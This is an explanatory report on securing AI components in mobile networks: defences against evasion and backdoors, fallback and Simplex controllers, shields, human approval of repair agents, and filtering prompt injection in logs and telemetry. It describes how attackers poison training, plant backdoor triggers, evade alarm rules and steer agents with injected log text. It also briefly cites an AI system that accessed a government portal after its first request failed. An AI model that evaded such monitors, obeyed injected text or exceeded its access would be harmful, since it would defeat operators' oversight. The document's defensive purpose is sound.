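*Mitigating Evasion Attack*, a textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, describes adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the three main classes of defence that have proved resilient. Distillation is not among them. Unlike the other defences discussed so far, randomized smoothing and formal verification can guarantee that a model's answer will stay the same under any change to the input up to a given size, including changes nobody has thought of yet.

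Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If nearly all copies agree, a small change to the input can't overturn the vote. For a model with two possible outputs, the vote is safe against any change of length less than

r = s × Φ⁻¹(p),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With p = 99% and s = 0.25, r is about 0.58.

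That is not much protection for the interference xApp. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. Changing each of the 60 performance figures by 0.1 gives a length of about 0.77, which slightly more noise would cover. Changing every number in the spectrogram by the same amount gives a length of 12.8. If those numbers run from 0 to 1, noise strong enough to cover that change would obscure the spectrogram.

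Formal verification proves mathematically that no change within the limit can alter the model's answer for a given input. The work grows quickly with the size of the model, but the version that reads performance figures has only 6,546 parameters, so verifying it is probably realistic. However, a proof covers only the inputs checked, and it doesn't show that the answer is correct.

### Cleaning inputs and combining models

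Input cleaning repairs the data before it reaches the model and leaves the model itself unchanged. The simplest methods round off numbers, cap extreme values or average neighbouring ones, which can remove an attacker's small, calculated changes. A more elaborate method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. If trained only on normal data, it reconstructs normal patterns well and tends to lose anything unusual.

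The telemetry detector described earlier withholds the records it flags, whereas cleaning passes on a repaired version, so the xApp still has data on which to base its decision. But cleaning can also remove genuine events, which is a problem for an xApp meant to detect unusual signals. If the autoencoder was not trained on a certain kind of jammer, it may turn the jammer's spectrogram into one of a quiet channel.

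An ensemble combines several models, usually by majority vote. Suppose three versions of the interference xApp are each wrong on 2.1% of samples, as the version that reads performance figures was, and their mistakes are independent. The vote fails only if at least two are wrong at once, which has a probability of

3 × 0.021² × 0.979 + 0.021³ ≈ 0.0013.

At one decision a second, mistakes would fall from 1,800 a day to about 110. Under attack, however, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because models trained on the same data often share weaknesses. An input that causes one model to make a mistake may well do the same to the others.

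A network can also switch between models so that an attacker doesn't know which one is in use, which is a form of moving target defence. *Towards Secure Intelligent O-RAN Architecture* (2024) describes a test with four differently configured models that decide which service requests to admit. An attacker corrupted one randomly chosen model during training. The admission rate fell by 21%, compared with 87% without protection.

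If the network used each of the four models equally often, corrupting one should cause a loss of about a quarter of 87%, or 22%. The benefit therefore seems to come entirely from using the corrupted model less. An attacker who knew about the switching would try to corrupt all four.

*Mitigating ML-Driven Adversarial Attacks on xApps Using Dynamic Defense Mechanisms* (Kakani, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate defence xApp that checks whether a sequence of measurements develops normally, compares the answers of an ensemble of neural networks, and measures how sharply a model's output responds to changes in its input. On an open-source O-RAN testbed, the defence xApp protected a detection xApp from a malicious xApp that altered performance figures in real time.

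Carlini and Wagner's attack cut the detection xApp's accuracy from 92% to 16%, and the defence brought it back up to as much as 84%. Even at 84%, roughly one answer in six is wrong, twice the rate without an attack. The basic iterative method, another attack on the detection xApp, cut accuracy to about 10%, and the defence raised it to 93%. The 93% may not be directly comparable, since Kakani and colleagues describe it as accuracy in detecting the attack. In their summary of the work, they mention no attacker who knew of the defence xApp and tried to fool it as well.

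### A language model as the detector

Some detectors read text instead of numbers. Phones and base stations exchange named messages when they set up a connection, and an unusual sequence can reveal an attack. Dayaratne and colleagues studied what happens when a malicious xApp replaces letters in the stored message names with near-identical characters from other alphabets. They compared an existing autoencoder detector with one that uses a language model, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

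The data contained 1,016 messages, including 20 from denial-of-service attacks. Dayaratne and colleagues altered two attack messages and three normal ones. They trained ten versions of the autoencoder, which processed between one and ten messages at a time. All ten crashed at the first altered message because their software could not convert the unfamiliar characters into numbers.

The language model processed every message without crashing and took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds for each, on a large data-centre graphics processor. But it was bad at finding attacks. Its F1 score was between 0.087 and 0.319, depending on how many messages it read at once. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of attacks found:

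F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the language model had found every attack, an F1 score of 0.319 would mean that about four in five of its alarms were false (a precision of 19%). Before the alterations, the autoencoders scored above 0.75 with most settings. The language model was small, dated from 2024 and had no training for this task, so a newer or specially trained one would probably do better.

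Dayaratne and colleagues designed the alterations to defeat older detectors. An attacker who expected a language model might try prompt injection instead. The crashes also have a much simpler fix, which is ordinary input checking. The mobile standards define the message names, so a few lines of code could compare each name with the official list and raise an alarm if it doesn't match. The altered names would then be evidence of tampering.

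### When several sites train one model

None of these methods prevents poisoning in federated learning, in which several sites train a model together without sharing their data. Each site trains a copy on its own recordings and sends the changes in the weights to a central server. The server averages the changes, updates the shared model and sends it back for another round. An operator might train the interference xApp this way across hundreds of base stations.

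With a plain average, one hijacked site can spoil the result for everyone. Suppose five sites propose changes to one weight. The four honest sites send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the hijacked one sends −20. The average is −3.2, so the shared model moves sharply in the wrong direction.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation that extreme values can't change much. The median, or middle value, is 1.0 here. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.97. Other methods compare whole sets of changes and keep those close to most of the others.

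Robust aggregation depends on most sites being honest. If an attacker controls three of the five, the attacker can set the median to any value. An attacker with a single site can still shift the model slightly each round by keeping its changes within the normal spread. Honest sites may also differ for good reasons. If only one base station stands next to a port with unusual radar interference, its changes will look like an attack and may be discarded, even though they contain information that the other sites lack. Robust aggregation can also conflict with privacy methods that hide each site's changes from the server, because the server needs to compare those changes.

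### Backdoors in models that an operator buys

An operator that buys a finished model cannot control how the vendor trained it. If the operator can inspect the model's internals, it has several ways to find and remove a backdoor. One is to search for the smallest change that pushes every input towards the same output. If a very small change is enough, it may be the backdoor's trigger, and the operator can retrain the model to give correct answers when that change is present. Another is to switch off the parts of the model that stay inactive on clean data, since they may contain a backdoor, and then train the rest a little more to restore accuracy.

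Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ORAN-DEFEND* that such methods need the training data or access to the model's internals. A vendor that sells its xApp as a sealed program provides neither. A defence for a sealed policy therefore has to work from the outside, while the policy is running. Uddin and colleagues chose to clean the policy's inputs. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses Monte Carlo planning, which simulates many possible sequences of actions, and discusses O-RAN as a setting where learned policies are exposed to attack.

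Their method relies on the fact that network measurements tend to rise and fall together. When signal quality drops, so does throughput, while errors increase. It works as follows:

1. The operator runs the xApp in a trusted test cell, where no trigger is present, and records the measurements.
2. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the main directions in which the measurements vary together.
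3. On the live network, a filter replaces each new set of measurements with the closest one that these directions can produce.
4. The xApp receives the filtered version. If the filter had to remove an unusually large part, it also raises an alarm.

Written as a formula, with s for the new measurements, m for their clean average and U for the matrix of main directions, the filtered version is

ŝ = m + UUᵀ(s − m).

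If two measurements are always equal under normal conditions, every clean point lies on the line (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on. When a trigger shifts (3, 3) to (4, 2), the filter removes the trigger by moving the point back to the nearest point on the line, (3, 3). But if the trigger shifts (3, 3) to (2, 2), the point is still on the line, so it looks like an ordinary bad moment and passes through unchanged.

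Uddin and colleagues tested the filter on measurements recorded from Colosseum, a large network emulator. Each input held eight measurements at 20 points in time, or 160 numbers, and the filter kept 20 directions. The xApp could take only two actions, one that maintained service quality and one that harmed it. The researchers planted backdoors with four published methods and measured how much of the lost performance the filter recovered.

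In the main test, it recovered 100% for all four backdoors. But that test restricted the triggers to the part of the data that the filter removes. In a second test, the triggers changed the measurements freely, and the results were very different:

| Method used to plant the backdoor | Share of the trigger outside the main directions | Recovery with the filter | Recovery with an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
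| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

The alarm did little better than chance for the last three. The autoencoder did far better because it can learn patterns more complicated than straight lines, though it needs more training. Uddin and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the autoencoder and designed a trigger to survive it. A separate classifier separated triggered from clean data perfectly, but it was trained on examples of both, and an operator who suspects a backdoor wouldn't normally have examples of the trigger.

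The trusted test cell also matters because the filter has to be set up with clean data. When triggered data made up 10% of the setup measurements in the second test, recovery for BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero because the filter had learned to treat the trigger as normal. In the main test, as few as eight clean samples were enough. But the backdoor remains in the model, so the operator has to run the filter for as long as it uses the xApp.

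## The view that the network must be able to run without its AI

Supporters of fallback expect every defence to fail at some point, so they want the network to detect the problem, limit the damage and switch to a method that doesn't depend on the model. If an xApp has a backdoor, for example, they would rather be able to run the network without it than filter its inputs indefinitely.

This approach covers both accidents and attacks. If the base station can return to its own radio settings whenever the interference xApp goes wrong, engineers can wait until afterwards to work out whether the cause was a faulty software update, a new type of jammer or poisoned training data.

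Older algorithms did most of these jobs before AI did, so a network may lose little by going back to them. Without its AI scheduler, for instance, T-Mobile would presumably lose about the 10% in spectrum use that it had gained. A few newer components have no older algorithm to fall back on. When a repair agent fails, only the engineers who did the work before it can take over.

### Limits on what a model may command

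The simplest protection is a fixed check between the model and the network. For the power-saving rApp, an operator could require at least one of the site's two extra cells to stay on whenever traffic is above a certain level. An attacker might still trick the rApp into choosing the most harmful option, but the check would block the command before it reached the site. Such a rule is only a few lines long, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a neural network.

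A limit can also apply to how quickly an rApp makes changes. If it may change only five sites an hour, a bad model causes damage slowly enough for someone to notice.

Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, applied rules like these to a learned controller for slicing, which divides radio capacity among services with different needs. The controller could raise or lower a share of capacity by 10%, change the scheduling method, do both, or do nothing. In a simulation driven by recorded network data, 16.8% of its proposals broke the rules, but every action the system carried out followed them. The researchers point out that the checking stage ensured this, and that the model itself had not learned to follow the rules.

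With a fixed rule and no learned policy, service recovered within ten steps in 97.6% of cases, compared with 90.6% with the full system. The rule had an advantage because it matched the simulator's assumptions about how the network responds, and a real network would fit those assumptions less closely. Still, an operator should probably run this comparison before buying a learned controller.

Output limits don't protect the interference xApp. Both of its possible outputs are allowed, so checking the output alone can't show when it is wrong.

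### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody has proved safe with a simple, verified one. The complex controller runs the system under normal conditions, and a monitor switches control to the simple one before the system reaches a dangerous state. The architecture dates from the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), and engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines.

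The simple controller doesn't have to do the same job. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller can only roll the aircraft and pull up, which isn't enough to complete a mission but is enough to avoid the crash.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Let x be the current state of the system, u the command that the complex controller proposes, and F(x, u) the state that would follow. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system within its limits. The monitor accepts the command only if

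F(x, u) is in R.

Suppose the power-saving rApp has switched off a site's extra cells. The remaining cell can carry 100 units of traffic, the extra cells take five minutes to wake, and traffic never grows by more than 4 units a minute. The simple controller wakes every cell and leaves them all on. Traffic could grow by 20 units while the cells wake, so the monitor has to act by the time traffic reaches 80 units. If it acts at 90, the remaining cell could be overloaded for two and a half minutes.

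The answer depends on the figure of 4 units a minute, which a stadium emptying after a match could exceed. Physics determines F for an aircraft, but traffic depends on what people decide to do, so it is hard to carry over the strongest results from other fields. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports that a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, stayed within its safety limits even when an attacker altered the inputs of its neural controller. That kind of protection also depends on the monitor having accurate data about the system. On a RIC, the monitor and the xApp may well read the same data store, so one false record could cause errors in both. A monitor that used the base station's own error counts would be harder to attack this way.

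Proving in advance that the backup is safe isn't always practical either, since a good backup may itself be a complicated program. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The method doesn't require knowing how the main controller or the backup works inside. In one case study, it prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

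There also has to be a rule for when the AI regains control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design it never does. Their version retrains the neural controller after a failure and later returns control to it. A mobile operator is unlikely to accept permanently losing an AI component after one alarm, but restoring control too early could leave the site switching repeatedly between two controllers. Setting the threshold for regaining control below the one for losing it helps prevent this. In the example above, the rApp might lose control at 80 units and regain it only below 60.

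### Shields for learned policies

A shield corrects individual commands and leaves the rest to the learned policy. It is particularly useful in reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) warns that these trials can affect users immediately in a live RAN.

In the strict version, engineers write down a model of the environment and a safety requirement. A program then calculates the risk of every action in every state, and the shield hides any action whose risk is above a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in small grid worlds, including one where an adversary chases the agent. There, the program calculates risk as if the adversary always makes its best move, which is the right assumption for a network under attack.

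A network has far more states than a grid world, though. Eftekhari and colleagues' controller takes ten numbers as input and has six possible actions. Even if each number had only ten levels, a complete table would need 60 billion risk values. Researchers in RAN control therefore tend to estimate the risk.

Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025), in *SafeSlice*, trained a separate model to predict the delay that users would experience after each way of dividing the capacity. If the policy's choice a would break a delay limit, the safety layer replaces it with the closest choice a′ that wouldn't:

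minimise ½‖a′ − a‖², subject to: predicted delay of a′ ≤ limit, for every slice.

For example, a policy might allocate 30% of capacity to gaming, 50% to video and 20% to everything else, when gaming needs 40% to stay within its limit. The squared distance from this allocation is 150 for a split of 40, 45 and 15, and 1,550 for a split of 60, 25 and 15. The layer picks the first split to preserve as much as possible of the policy's intended allocation.

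In tests that included real virtual-reality gaming traffic, SafeSlice reduced violations of the delay limit by up to 93% compared with the baselines, while using up to 22% less capacity. But the delay predictor is another AI component and can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. When a cell is badly overloaded, there may be no split of capacity that satisfies every limit, so the operator needs a rule for which service's limit to break. Nagib and colleagues mention an earlier design that avoided some of these problems by switching to a rule-based method, but that method had to search a grid of options and was too slow for real-time use.

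Better evidence comes from a live indoor 5G testbed with 14 phones. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned a neural slicing policy into short formulas that an engineer can read, and added a two-stage shield to check the formulas' commands. The first stage corrects obviously impossible commands. For example, if the formulas allocate 150% of the capacity, it scales the shares down to 100%. The second stage uses a small neural network to estimate whether the command will harm service. If the risk is too high, the shield reuses an earlier command that worked in the most similar recorded situation.

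Lu and colleagues then removed parts of the shield to see what each one contributed:

| Version | Reward, relative to the neural policy | Throughput target missed | Delay target missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neural policy | 1.00 | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| Formulas with full shield | 0.78 | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Formulas, second stage only | 0.76 | 12.0% | 5.9% |
| Formulas, first stage only | 0.75 | 6.8% | 10.7% |
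| Formulas, no shield | 0.62 | 17.6% | 15.8% |

The formulas missed the delay target about 26 times as often without the shield. The shield also brought their service violations below the original policy's level, but their total reward, which also counts efficient use of capacity, was still 22% lower. The table has no row for the neural policy with a shield, so it doesn't show what an operator would gain by shielding an existing xApp without changing its model.

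The same method reduced a handover policy, which decides when a phone should change cells, to a list of four if-then branches. With the shield, the list achieved 87% of the neural policy's reward. The quantities it compares still come from small neural networks. Without that dependence, it would be a natural backup controller in a Simplex design.

### Switching when inputs look unfamiliar

A shield needs a definition of an unsafe command, and sometimes nobody has one. Another approach is to watch for signs that the model is working outside the conditions it was trained for.

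The early networking experiment on this is *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020), which studied video streaming. A video player chooses the picture quality of each few seconds of video before downloading it, aiming for the best picture it can get without the video stalling. A neural policy called Pensieve made the choice, and the fallback was a simple rule based on how much video the player had already stored.

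The tests used six sets of network conditions, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial. Pensieve beat the simple rule every time it was tested on the conditions it had trained on. On unfamiliar conditions it usually lost to the rule, and sometimes to choosing the quality at random.

Rotman and colleagues compared three warning signals:

- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A separate detector learns what recent download speeds looked like in training and flags anything different.
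- **Disagreement about the action.** Five copies of the policy, trained from different starting points, choose different picture qualities.
- **Disagreement about the outcome.** Five models give different predictions of how well the current policy will do.

Across the 30 combinations of mismatched training and test conditions, all three signals improved on plain Pensieve in the worst case, the median and the average. Disagreement about the action was the least useful signal, and its average was still worse than choosing at random. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies had learned different but equally good policies, so they disagreed even in familiar conditions and the alarm threshold had to be set too loosely. The detector for unfamiliar inputs had the best worst-case and average results. It was also the fastest, taking about half a millisecond per decision, while the others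 took 3 or 4.

In familiar conditions, the protected versions did better than the simple rule but worse than Pensieve alone, because they sometimes switched to the rule unnecessarily. The experiment changed only the network conditions and did not test evasion attacks. The small input changes in such an attack could go undetected by a detector of unfamiliar inputs, or cause the same error in all five models.

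### How many alarms should trigger a switch

Needless switches to the fallback add up quickly. A controller that makes 10 decisions a second makes 864,000 a day. If its detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, it raises 864 a day. If each one puts the controller on its fallback for ten seconds, the network runs without its AI for 2.4 hours a day.

Rotman and colleagues' input detector therefore had to raise the alarm three times in a row before the player switched. If false alarms are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the next more likely, the expected number of needless switches a day is about

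864,000 × 0.001ⁿ,

where n is the number of consecutive alarms required. The price is a slower response to real trouble. If the detector catches a share q of the bad decisions, also independently, the average number of decisions before the switch is

(1 − qⁿ) / (qⁿ(1 − q)).

| Alarms in a row | Needless switches a day | Time to switch, detector catches 90% | Time to switch, detector catches 50% |
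|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 864 | 0.11 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.23 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 3 | 0.0009, or one in about three years | 0.37 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

The estimate of one needless switch in three years assumes that false alarms are independent, which is rarely true in a network. Whatever confuses the detector, such as a passing train or a crowd, usually lasts longer than a tenth of a second. Suppose the detector still raises 864 false alarms a day, but each one has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The alarms then come in about 432 runs, a quarter of which reach three alarms, causing 108 needless switches a day. An operator can find out the real figure only by running the detector on its own network for a while without letting it switch anything.

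An attacker can also exploit the rule by corrupting two decisions out of every three, which never sets off three alarms in a row. Counting alarms over a longer period, for instance five in the last twenty decisions, is safer. The attacker can instead set off alarms on purpose to force the network onto its fallback. The damage is then limited to the difference in performance between the AI and the older method, which is a good reason to keep the older method well maintained.

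### Going back to an earlier model

Rollback replaces a faulty model with a previous version. It suits the common case in which a model worked well until an update. The operator keeps the old version signed and ready to load, and restores it if dropped calls or errors rise after the update. Users keep most of the benefit of the AI, which they would lose if the operator switched to a fixed rule.

Rollback still leaves the network dependent on AI. If a new type of jammer has appeared, the old interference model won't recognise it either. A backdoor may have been there since the first version. If training data was poisoned, the operator has to know when the bad data arrived, because a model that learns continuously may have been training on it for months. So an operator also needs a non-AI fallback for when no earlier version is trustworthy.

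### Fallback in the mobile standards

3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that specifies mobile networks, has worked out how phones and base stations should manage AI in the radio link. Its draft *R2 input to TR 38.843* (2023) defines the terms of this "life cycle management". Monitoring means tracking how well a model performs. Deactivation disables a model, and switching replaces it with another model for the same feature. Fallback means returning to operation without a model. The draft leaves open whether the base station or the phone makes these decisions. The base station could act on its own initiative or at the phone's request. If the phone decides, it might or might not report what it has done.

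According to 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the binding rules in Release 19 cover positioning, the prediction of radio conditions, and beam management. Beam management is needed because a modern base station sends its signal in narrow beams, and the phone has to find the best one. Without AI, the phone might measure all 64 beams, while an AI model might predict the best of the 64 from measurements of only 16. The fallback is to measure all 64 again, which takes longer but works.

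If the model runs in the network, the base station monitors it and makes all the decisions, and 3GPP doesn't require it to tell the phone. If the model runs in the phone, the procedure is longer:

1. The base station sends the phone a configuration for the AI function.
2. The phone checks whether it has a suitable model for those conditions and reports back.
3. The phone or the base station activates the function, depending on the type of measurement report.
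4. If conditions change and the function no longer applies, the phone tells the base station but leaves the function on.
5. The base station should then deactivate it.

The base station also starts performance monitoring for a model in the phone and decides what to do about the results. This gives the network a single point of control, but an unsuitable function stays active until the base station responds. 3GPP also used "should" in the last step, which marks a recommendation in its documents, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement.

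Below that level, the phone has more freedom. Ericsson's *Solving standardization challenges in AI driven networks* explains that once a feature is active, the phone monitors its own models, picks the best one and switches between them with little involvement from the base station. The standards don't cover the models themselves, so it is probably largely up to the manufacturers how bad a model has to get before it is replaced.

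Rollback is less settled. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) lists rollback triggered by poor performance among the features the standards groups have agreed on. But 3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025), the change request that brought the rules above into Release 19, contains no rollback procedure.

The standards groups have also struggled with how to test this. In 2025 a 3GPP meeting listed it as a significant open issue whether monitoring can isolate one model's performance, because interference, scheduling and other AI models affect the same measurements. If throughput drops, the beam predictor may or may not be the cause. The same year, another 3GPP group discussed how quickly a phone must fall back to the conventional method. Qualcomm pointed out that after AI beam management is deactivated, the phone needs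 further configuration before that method can start. There may therefore be a gap in which neither method works properly.

The next models to be standardized make fallback harder because they run half in the phone and half in the base station. 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026) records that work on binding specifications for them was under way in February 2026. The phone's half compresses a report on radio conditions, and the base station's half reconstructs it. Neither half is useful alone, so if one side stops using its model, the other has to stop at the same time.

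### When the RIC is unavailable

O-RAN puts much of its AI outside the base station, in the RIC, which makes falling back on the base station alone almost automatic. The base station can connect phones, schedule their data and hand them over to other cells on its own, and the RIC adjusts how it does these things. In *Open RAN*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Salim S.I. and Lin looked at faults that shut down the E2 services linking the two. They note that the architecture is designed to keep working without these services, so phones may stay connected, though performance may suffer. They are more worried about vehicles that rely on the network to coordinate with each other, which could behave unpredictably. Among other things, they advise operators to make sure that the RAN can carry traffic even when parts of the RIC malfunction.

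The performance loss depends on what the base station does on its own. A commercial base station adapts its modulation and coding without the RIC, so it would lose less performance than the base station on the interference xApp's testbed.

The last command from the RIC can cause more trouble than the loss of the RIC itself. If an xApp gives 70% of a cell's capacity to one service just before it crashes, the base station may keep that allocation long after the demand has gone. A time limit on each command would solve this, since the base station could return to its default settings when no renewal arrives. The power-saving rApp needs the same precaution. If the non-real-time RIC fails at four in the morning with half the cells in a city in sleep mode, something other than the RIC has to reactivate them before people get up.

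## The view that people should approve what AI agents change

A time limit can undo an xApp's last command, but a repair agent's bad edit to a configuration file stays in place until someone reverses it. Supporters of human approval therefore want an engineer to check important changes before they reach the live network. They worry mainly about language-model agents. *Agentic AI in telecoms* (Okeleke, 2026) reports that most operators are still piloting these agents.

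### From a complaint to a repair

NGMN Alliance's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a publication from an association of mobile operators, describes how a group of agents might handle a fault:

1. A customer reports a problem, and a supervising agent reads the trouble ticket.
2. The supervising agent passes the case to an agent for the RAN, which shares the work among more specialised agents. They query each other and run tools and simulations.
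3. The RAN agent returns a likely cause, but with low confidence.
4. The supervising agent asks an agent for the core network, which may suggest a different cause and a conflicting repair.
5. The supervising agent compares the two diagnoses and settles the conflict.
6. The agents carry out the repair, with a person involved in high-risk steps, and check that service has recovered. If someone has to visit the site, an AI assistant helps the technician.

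The interference xApp takes in a fixed grid of numbers and gives one of two answers, so engineers can list everything it might do. A repair agent, however, reads free text, much of it from outside the company. An attacker can put text into a cloud log without breaking into anything. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that these logs record file names and request details exactly as the client wrote them, so it treats any log that a language model reads as untrusted input.

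Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian reads text from even more public sources. According to BTW Media, it scans online directories and social media for upcoming events that could overload the network. A fake concert announcement would probably, at worst, make the agent prepare for a crowd that never comes. Text written to steer the agent could do more harm, depending on what the agent is allowed to change.

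Those permissions can be broad. A wrong answer from the interference xApp reduces throughput in one cell, but routers exchange information about which destinations they can reach, so one wrong route can spread to routers the agent never changed. The wrong route can also cut off the connection engineers would use to fix it.

### Why operators keep a person involved

The effect of Deutsche Telekom's approval rule, which Tomás reported in October 2026, depends on which changes count as critical. Ahmed Hafez, who is responsible for AI in the company's networks, partly addressed this at a 2025 industry event, as TelecomTV reported in *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native*. He said that the company lets agents decide most actions and can reduce the risk by giving them a finite list of safe actions. A human team reviews what the agents do and can stop them at any point.

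Deutsche Telekom gives its business customers similar advice. In *How much should an AI agent be allowed to decide* (2026), two of its AI specialists recommend matching the level of control to the risk of each action. Customers can set the company's agent platform to always require approval for particularly critical actions.

RAN Guardian already makes some changes by itself. Geelen reports in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* that it triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. Of the 611 mobile sites that served about 130 events during the 2026 Carnival season, only five reached peak load, and RAN Guardian adjusted them during the events. Changes on that scale affect few people and are probably easy to reverse, so it is reasonable to leave them to an agent.

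Requiring approval for larger changes gives a person a chance to use knowledge that the agent lacks, and makes clear who made the decision. The NGMN Alliance holds operators accountable for everything their agents do, so an operator can't blame the software for an outage. The equipment maker Cisco also considers trust in autonomous networks to depend partly on human validation, according to *The Agentic Network* (Kinney, 2026).

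TM Forum, the industry association behind the autonomy levels that operators use, puts more weight on limits and proof. It urges operators to restrict agents' authority and verify their actions, as Daws (2026), in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*, reports. One of its projects, described in TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent, you cannot scale autonomy*, has four parts:

- **Identity:** only approved agents can operate.
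- **Policy:** the system checks every action against set limits.
- **Observability:** operators can see what agents do as they work with other agents and tools.
- **Evidence:** critical decisions leave a record that auditors can examine.

The project team demonstrated the design in 2026. Policy checks can stop a forbidden action, but the evidence comes only after the agent has acted, and it may prove only that the agent stayed within its limits while making a bad change. The evidence is still useful for deciding how much freedom to give the agent next time. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much autonomy an operator can safely grant if it can't prove what an agent did or why, and cites an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its first request failed. TM Forum and Accenture plan an industry certification for AI governance, according to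 Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture*.

### What an approver can't do

Some AI agents make decisions too fast for people to approve each one. An xApp that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, and the fastest control loops allow 10 milliseconds per decision. An engineer can instead approve the xApp's model and its limits in advance, then watch the results and step in when needed.

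Repair agents leave more time for human approval. NGMN Alliance lists human oversight of major decisions as a source of delay and wants people to handle only the exceptions at the next level of autonomy. But approval wouldn't necessarily cancel out the gain in speed. Geelen reports that RAN Guardian cut the time to manage a major event from hours to about a minute. If the old process took two hours and approval added ten minutes, the total would be 11 minutes, a reduction of more than 90%. The workload would also have been small, since 100 actions in a month is three or four a day.

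If agents proposed 200 changes a day, checking them at five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours, or two engineers' full working days. If one of the 200 were harmful, an engineer who approved everything without looking would still be right 99.5% of the time, and the daily routine would not reveal the habit. Even a reviewer who caught 80% of the harmful proposals would let one through every five days on average. An operator could measure how often reviewers catch harmful proposals by occasionally inserting one that it knows to be bad and blocking it before it takes effect if it is approved.

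Approval also fails if the same false information misleads both the agent and the engineer. An agent that reads false logs will write a false explanation, probably a convincing one. Deutsche Telekom plans to have several agents assess possible causes together in MINDR, RAN Guardian's successor, to reduce false positives. That should catch some ordinary mistakes, but agents that rely on the same altered telemetry may all agree on the wrong cause. The engineer needs evidence from another source, such as error counts read directly from the router.

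The tools for approving agents' changes are not ready. The NGMN Alliance finds that current industry frameworks give too little guidance on how engineers should receive cases from agents and check or override the agents' decisions. Many of the dashboards engineers would need don't exist yet.

### Keeping instructions out of the data

An agent that resists prompt injection sends fewer bad proposals to the engineer. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) sets out four ways to give logs to a model that assists security staff:

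| Method | What the model receives or may write | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Log fields as ordinary text | Nothing separates data from instructions |
| Structured | Tagged fields, with a statement that their contents are untrusted data | The model may follow the contents anyway |
| Sanitised | The same, with suspicious phrases removed | Different wording may get past the filter |
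| Constrained | Tagged fields, with answers limited to fixed verdicts and three pre-written repairs | The model may pick the wrong verdict or repair |

The study treats these methods as baselines, not complete solutions. The last method rules out harmful text in the answer, however the attacker words the log entry. But an attacker who wants a break-in classified as "benign" doesn't need the model to write anything unusual.

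Cleaning telemetry according to its structure has worked better. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which attackers sent requests that left misleading entries in the telemetry of computer clusters. These entries led the agents managing the clusters to compromise them. Structure-aware cleaning blocked the attacks without hurting the agents' normal performance.

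This approach suits telemetry because most of it consists of times, error codes and counts in a known format. A filter can keep those and substitute a neutral placeholder for any text that an outsider could have written. Trouble tickets are harder to clean because they contain mostly the customer's own words. The filter would also not detect a false number in the right format, such as a packet loss figure faked by a hijacked base station.

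Operators should compare sources when numbers may be false. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who alters a coding agent's success records. It recommends comparing the events sent with the events received, looking for one source that accounts for most of the failures, and checking whether anyone has changed the definition of success. In a mobile network, if one base station sent 90% of the reports about a failing link, the operator should check that base station before moving any traffic.

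Other designs are built on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model, so they put fixed code between the model and the network. In *PocketAgents* (2026), a library of agents for defending computer systems, an agent can only submit a report. Ordinary code checks that the report has the right format and that the requested action is on an approved list. The design also calls for a check that any device or other item named in the report appears in the telemetry the agent received.

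*NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions that reach network-operations agents, recommends making this kind of check the final safety boundary. Before a high-impact action, the system should compare the request with trusted change records, maintenance windows, the devices covered and the approved patches. If a record is missing or doesn't match, the agent should collect more logs or open a ticket instead. The agent can still help diagnose a fault when it isn't authorised to repair it. These checks work regardless of how an attacker phrases an instruction, but they don't establish whether an authorised repair is a good idea.

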